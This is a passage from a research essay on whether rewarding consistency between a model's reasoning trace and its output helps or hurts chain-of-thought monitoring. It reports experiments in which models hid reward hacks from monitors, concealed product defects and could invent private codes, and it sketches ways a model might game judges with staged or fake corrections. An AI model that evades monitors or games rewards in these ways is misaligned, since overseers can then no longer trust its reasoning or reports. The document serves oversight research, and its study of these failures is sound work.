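Developers can probably reward consistency without punishing revision if the reward ignores statements the model has openly taken back. This rule needs a judge that can tell genuine withdrawals from fake ones, which a model might learn to write. No published experiment appears to have tested it. The best evidence comes from a different reward. It favored agreement between the trace and the output, and it made several models easier to monitor.

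### Leaving the trace out of the reward

A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why traces should then stay informative. Training never punishes the model for what it writes in the trace, and it favors whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. A correction like step 6 of the ten-step trace helps the model do that, so it should survive. The evidence so far is fairly good. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of its time.

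*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers can even make traces easier to monitor. But it links this improvement to less varied responses, and suggests that the model comes to reason in narrower, more predictable patterns. Such a model might well reconsider less often. A rising monitorability score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still revises its reasoning visibly, even when the reward doesn't target revisions.

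Rewarding only results also fails to discourage right answers that rest on contradictory reasoning. It doesn't fully protect the trace either, because a reward for the style of the final answer can affect the trace too, and OpenAI expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor regardless.

### Exempting statements that the model withdraws

A judge that looks for contradictions could borrow the idea, proposed by Jia and colleagues for step-by-step graders, of deleting whatever the model withdraws. It would then penalize the trace only if two of the remaining claims conflicted. (The step labels that credit a model for ending an error work on a similar principle.)

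The effect depends on what counts as a withdrawal. A lenient judge would let each new claim replace the old one automatically, so only the latest reading of the length would matter. A strict judge would require the model to write that the earlier reading was wrong. The table applies both rules to the ten-step trace, using the weights for correctness and consistency that Luo and colleagues chose:

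| Version of the trace | No exemption | Latest claim replaces earlier ones | Only open withdrawals exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the mistake, admits it in step 6 and ends at A | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Does the same without the admission | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Changes its leading answer in step 6, but never writes the mistake down | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Runs smoothly to B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lenient rule stops punishing revision but gives the model no reason to mention it. The strict rule is better for oversight because a model that has already written down its mistake gets more reward by admitting it. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the two right answers with flagged traces had an advantage of about −0.89. If the judge had flagged them only for open corrections, the strict rule would raise their advantage to +0.58, the same as for the other right answers.

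A trace that leaves out the mistake still scores 2.0, so even small errors by the judge could matter. If the judge missed one in five open withdrawals, an honestly corrected trace would score 1.82 on average, and concealing the mistake would again score slightly higher. A developer could estimate this error rate before training by giving the judge pairs of traces that are identical except that one admits the mistake.

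A model could also exploit the exemption by writing something like "ignore anything above that conflicts with this", which would withdraw every conflicting claim without identifying a mistake. The judge should therefore exempt a claim only if the model identifies it and explains what was wrong or what replaces it. The judge should also check that later steps don't rely on the claim. If the model wrote that it had misread the units as metres but kept a total calculated in metres, the contradiction would remain.

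Rewards based on probabilities, like CoVo, have no statements to exempt. A developer could instead score only the part of the trace after the last open withdrawal, which would raise the ten-step trace's score from −0.1 to 1 under the simpler version. But a model could then avoid being penalized for a long stretch of wavering by announcing a correction just before the end.

### Reinforcing the check but not the mistake

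An outcome reward reinforces a corrected mistake along with its correction. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. Their models solve multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles by generating one step at a time and labelling it as right or wrong. If the model labels a step as wrong, the program discards the step and the model tries again. During reinforcement learning, a rejected step gets an advantage of zero, but its label gets the advantage of the whole attempt.

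In the ten-step trace, this method would give steps 3 to 5 an advantage of zero. If 4 of 16 attempts were right, step 6 would get about 1.7. Since an advantage of zero is neither a penalty nor a reward, training wouldn't teach the model to hide the mistake or to make mistakes in order to correct them. Yu and colleagues adopted the method because their models could otherwise rely too heavily on reflection and write needlessly long traces.

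Their theory also shows that corrections can be valuable even when the checking is mediocre. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, wrongly rejects 30% of its correct steps and wrongly accepts 20% of its incorrect ones. If it can retry as often as necessary, the probability that an accepted step is right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

Over ten steps, the chance of reaching the right answer is about 50%, compared with 11% without any checking.

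The transformers in these experiments were very different from commercial reasoning models. They had between 1 million and 16 million parameters, and they didn't use natural language, so the program could always identify which step a label rejected. In ordinary text, a judge would have to work out which sentences the model had rejected. Training also cut an attempt off once the model accepted a clear error, because this simple system couldn't go back and fix it. The ten-step trace, in which the model identifies its mistake three steps late, would have ended at step 3.

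Reinforcement learning didn't clearly improve the checking, either. In multiplication, the models rejected fewer correct steps after training but accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on steps during training, which needless retries use up. A model can therefore learn to accept more of its own mistakes even when no reward penalizes contradictions.

### Rewarding corrections directly

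A developer could instead reward the model for good corrections. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for stories, reports and other texts that have no single right answer. A judge finds each passage in the trace where the model identifies a problem in its draft and proposes a fix. The passage scores +1 if the problem is genuine, the fix is suitable and the final text implements it. Otherwise it scores −1. The average score becomes part of the reward only if the final text is at least as good as a reference text.

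Compared with reinforcement learning on the final text alone, this raised a score for the quality of corrections from 0.660 to 0.805 on a writing benchmark. The overall writing score rose from 82.2 to 83.8, and traces became 20% shorter. The quality score uses the same three criteria as the reward, so the increase mainly shows that the model learned to score well with the judge. The shorter traces are more reassuring, because they suggest the model wasn't simply adding corrections to increase its reward.

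Requiring the final text to include the fix is a kind of consistency reward. It usefully penalizes corrections that the model writes but doesn't act on, but it could also penalize an honest reversal. If the model proposes a change, then realizes that the draft was right and leaves it alone, the passage may score −1.

The reward doesn't test whether the model ever believed what it corrects, so a model could plant an obvious flaw in its draft and then correct it. Suppose the final text and the corrections each count for half of the reward, and a trace with no corrections gets zero for the second half. An excellent text from a flawless draft would earn 0.5, while the same text with a staged correction would earn 1.0. Giving traces that need no correction full marks for the second half would remove this incentive.

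The training examples for *R2-Write* already contain something close to staging. One model criticized a draft, and the model that wrote the draft then presented the criticism as its own reflection. The instructions encouraged phrases such as "Wait, I found that...". The flaws could be real, but the writer had not found them itself. A monitor reading traces in this style would find evidence of weaknesses in the draft, but less evidence of whether the model changed its mind.

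It may be safer to reward good reasoning and see whether revision follows. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, train models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. The reward is the average of three scores:

- whether the answer is correct
- how much of the evidence the trace addresses
- whether the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, instead of assuming an explanation and defending it

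Backtracking, defined as identifying an error and changing direction, was measured but was not part of the reward. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average backtracking score was 0.69 before training, 0.93 after training on correctness alone and 1.09 after training with the full reward. Accuracy was also higher with the full reward than with correctness alone on all 11 test tasks.

So rewarding how a model reasons doesn't necessarily reduce open revision. The third score might even discourage early commitment, because traces that start from a conclusion score lower on it. Salimi and colleagues chose their two reasoning scores partly because these would be harder for a model to inflate by writing more or hedging. However, a language model scored the backtracking, and nobody compared it with changes in the reasoning model's leading answer, so some of the increase could be backtracking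 without a real change of mind.

### A consistency reward that made monitoring easier

Bakker and Anwar provide the strongest counterexample to the claim that every consistency reward harms oversight. Their October 2026 paper develops the reward they had used earlier to prevent concealment. The reward favors traces that make the model's own output more predictable. It estimates *conditional mutual information*, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. It requires no answer key, labels or monitor.

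They made two changes to the earlier version. Traces above the 75th percentile of their group all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also limit how much the model may change what it does after a given trace. Without this limit, a model could raise its score by inventing a private code, for instance by using a harmless phrase whenever a hack was about to follow. The training problem is then to

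maximize *R* subject to *D*(new model ‖ original model) ≤ *ε*

*R* is the average reward after capping the highest scores. *D* measures how far the output probabilities have moved for the same prompt and trace, and *ε* is the largest *D* allowed. The *R* term changes only how the model writes its traces, and the *D* term acts only on its outputs.

They tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor in different ways. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to answer science questions briefly. A judge's rating of how complete and readable its traces were had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Simply rewarding longer traces was competitive for this model, but not for the other two.

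Another was the small coding model that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. It had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects, and other documents had described a monitor that would have it shut down if its trace revealed this. The table shows how these two models changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
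| Coding model: attempts that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support agent: denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support agent: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Together, these figures give a drop in undetected hacks from about 85% to 17% of attempts, and in undetected denials from about 34% to 2% of cases with a defect. Much of the gain came from better behavior rather than fuller disclosure. The coding model more often wrote the kind of trace that led it to a correct program, and its success rate on tests that included a hidden one rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

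In a December summary, Bakker and Anwar report that agreement between trace and output increased across their settings. Before training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that worked only for the visible tests. After training, its trace more often described what the program did. Anwar and colleagues had considered whether rewarding this agreement might lead a model to copy its output into the trace. But when Bakker and Anwar deleted the copied answers they detected, monitorability hardly changed.

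### Does it protect revisions or only the final rationale?

This reward mainly protects the final rationale, since the ten-step trace scores about the same with or without its admission.

But unresolved doubt does lower the reward. In the earlier example, where half of the traces led to A and half to B, a trace that clearly led to A scored about 0.69. A trace that ended undecided, with A at 60% and B at 40%, would score 0.18 if the model then answered A and −0.22 if it answered B. Training concentrates on the least informative traces, so it would put particular pressure on a model that is honestly undecided at the end of its trace.

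Anwar and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that monitorability can't get worse if training adds information about the output to the trace and never removes any. But a corrected mistake may carry no information about the output, so a model could leave it out of the trace and still meet this condition.

One of Bakker and Anwar's results suggests that some visible changes of mind disappear. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests and had monitors read part of each trace to predict whether the answer would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the three sets of requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, partly because fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply that the answer didn't carry out.

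Bakker and Anwar count this as an improvement, because an abandoned plan misleads a monitor predicting the answer. But a written plan that the model later drops can be a visible change of mind. In the accounting example, it would show the developer that the agent had been tempted. The safety model may have stopped forming such plans or only stopped writing them down, and the analysis doesn't show which. Monitors could therefore predict a model's actions more accurately but have less evidence of what it considered.

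### How to test a particular reward

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence on training pressure as inconsistent, so a developer would do well to test a specific consistency reward directly. That means training the same model in three ways:

1. with an outcome reward only
2. with an added penalty for contradictions
3. with the same penalty, but exempting open withdrawals

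The runs should use the same problems and sampling settings. Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made reflection frequent only when they sampled attempts with more randomness, so a difference in settings could be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

The developer should then compare versions of the three models that are equally accurate, since a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to correct. The developer should also make a separate comparison on problems where the original model's first idea was wrong.

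For each model, the developer would count written revisions, using human readers or a judge whose labels people have checked. Probes or forced answers would show how often the leading answer shifts. Planting errors in the traces would show how often the model recovers and whether it does so openly or silently. Finally, a monitor would read the traces and try to identify the changes of mind.

*Monitoring Monitorability* describes three types of evaluation that would suit this last measurement.

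*Intervention* evaluations change the model's input and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. A developer could give the model the same problem with and without a misleading hint about the units. The developer would tell the monitor in both cases that the hint was present, so the monitor would have to judge from the model's response whether the hint affected the answer.

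*Process* evaluations use problems with only a few routes to the right answer, and check whether the monitor can find evidence that the model took one of them. To adapt this to revision, the developer could lead the model to assume a length is in metres, then reveal halfway through that it is in feet. If the model still solved the problem correctly, the developer would know without a probe that it had changed its mind.

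*Outcome-property* evaluations rely on a fact about the result that the developer can check independently, such as whether a program passed tests that no honest solution could pass. Here, that fact could be whether the model's final answer differs from the one it gave when forced to answer midway through its reasoning.

The paper scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged)

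A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The developer should also test a monitor that sees only the model's actions and final answers, because the difference shows how much the trace adds.

### What the results could look like

The following figures are invented for illustration. A developer collects 1,000 traces before and after training with a contradiction penalty, and no trace contains more than one shift in the leading answer:

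| | Shifts | Written | Silent | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| After training, result 1 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| After training, result 2 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% |

In result 1, the model changes its mind less often but is just as open about it. It may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be committing early. Researchers can test which is more likely by planting errors in its reasoning. If the model recovered from 60 of 100 planted errors before training and still recovers from about 60, it has kept its ability to reconsider. If it now recovers from only 25, it is more likely to be committing early. The planted errors should resemble the model's own reasoning, because models often correct errors from other sources more easily than their own.

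In result 2, the silent share has risen from 30% to 75%, and a monitor that relies on written revisions now misses most changes of mind. But the number of silent shifts is still 30, so the penalty may have eliminated 60 open revisions and left the silent ones as they were, rather than teaching the model to hide its changes of mind. To check, the developer could return to the problems on which the original model openly corrected itself. If the leading answer still shifts on those problems but the text no longer mentions it, open revisions have become silent ones.

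The choice of metric also matters in this example. Suppose a monitor finds every written shift, misses every silent one and wrongly flags 5% of the traces without a shift. Its g-mean² is 0.67 before training and in result 1, but 0.24 in result 2. The more familiar F1 score would fall from 0.65 to 0.48 in result 1, even though the model still writes out the same share of its shifts, because with fewer real shifts, false alarms make up more of the flags. In result 2, g-mean² is about the same as for random guessing, but a flag from this monitor would still be informative, since it flags 25% of the traces with a shift and only 5% of the others.

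### How probe errors could mislead the test

The silent share is only as reliable as the method that detects the shifts. A probe fitted to the original model is inaccurate on some hard questions, and it may fail on the new model because training changes a model's internal activations. The developer would need to fit and check a separate probe for each run.

False detections inflate the silent share because the text almost never mentions a shift that didn't happen. Suppose the probe reports 20 false shifts in each set of 1,000 traces, and the text mentions none of them. The silent share would then appear to be 42% before training and 53% in result 1. The developer would see an increase in silent revision even though the traces mentioned the same share of real shifts as before.

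Counting a shift only when the probe and a forced answer agree would remove some of these errors but would also miss some real shifts. Problems that reveal new information halfway through offer a better check, because the developer knows when the leading answer should change. The developer can estimate the probe's error rates by counting how often it misses those changes and how often it reports shifts on easy problems where the forced answer never moves, then correct the silent share for them. Small samples add uncertainty too. With only 40 shifts, a measured silent share of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect the jump to 75% but not a rise to 40%.
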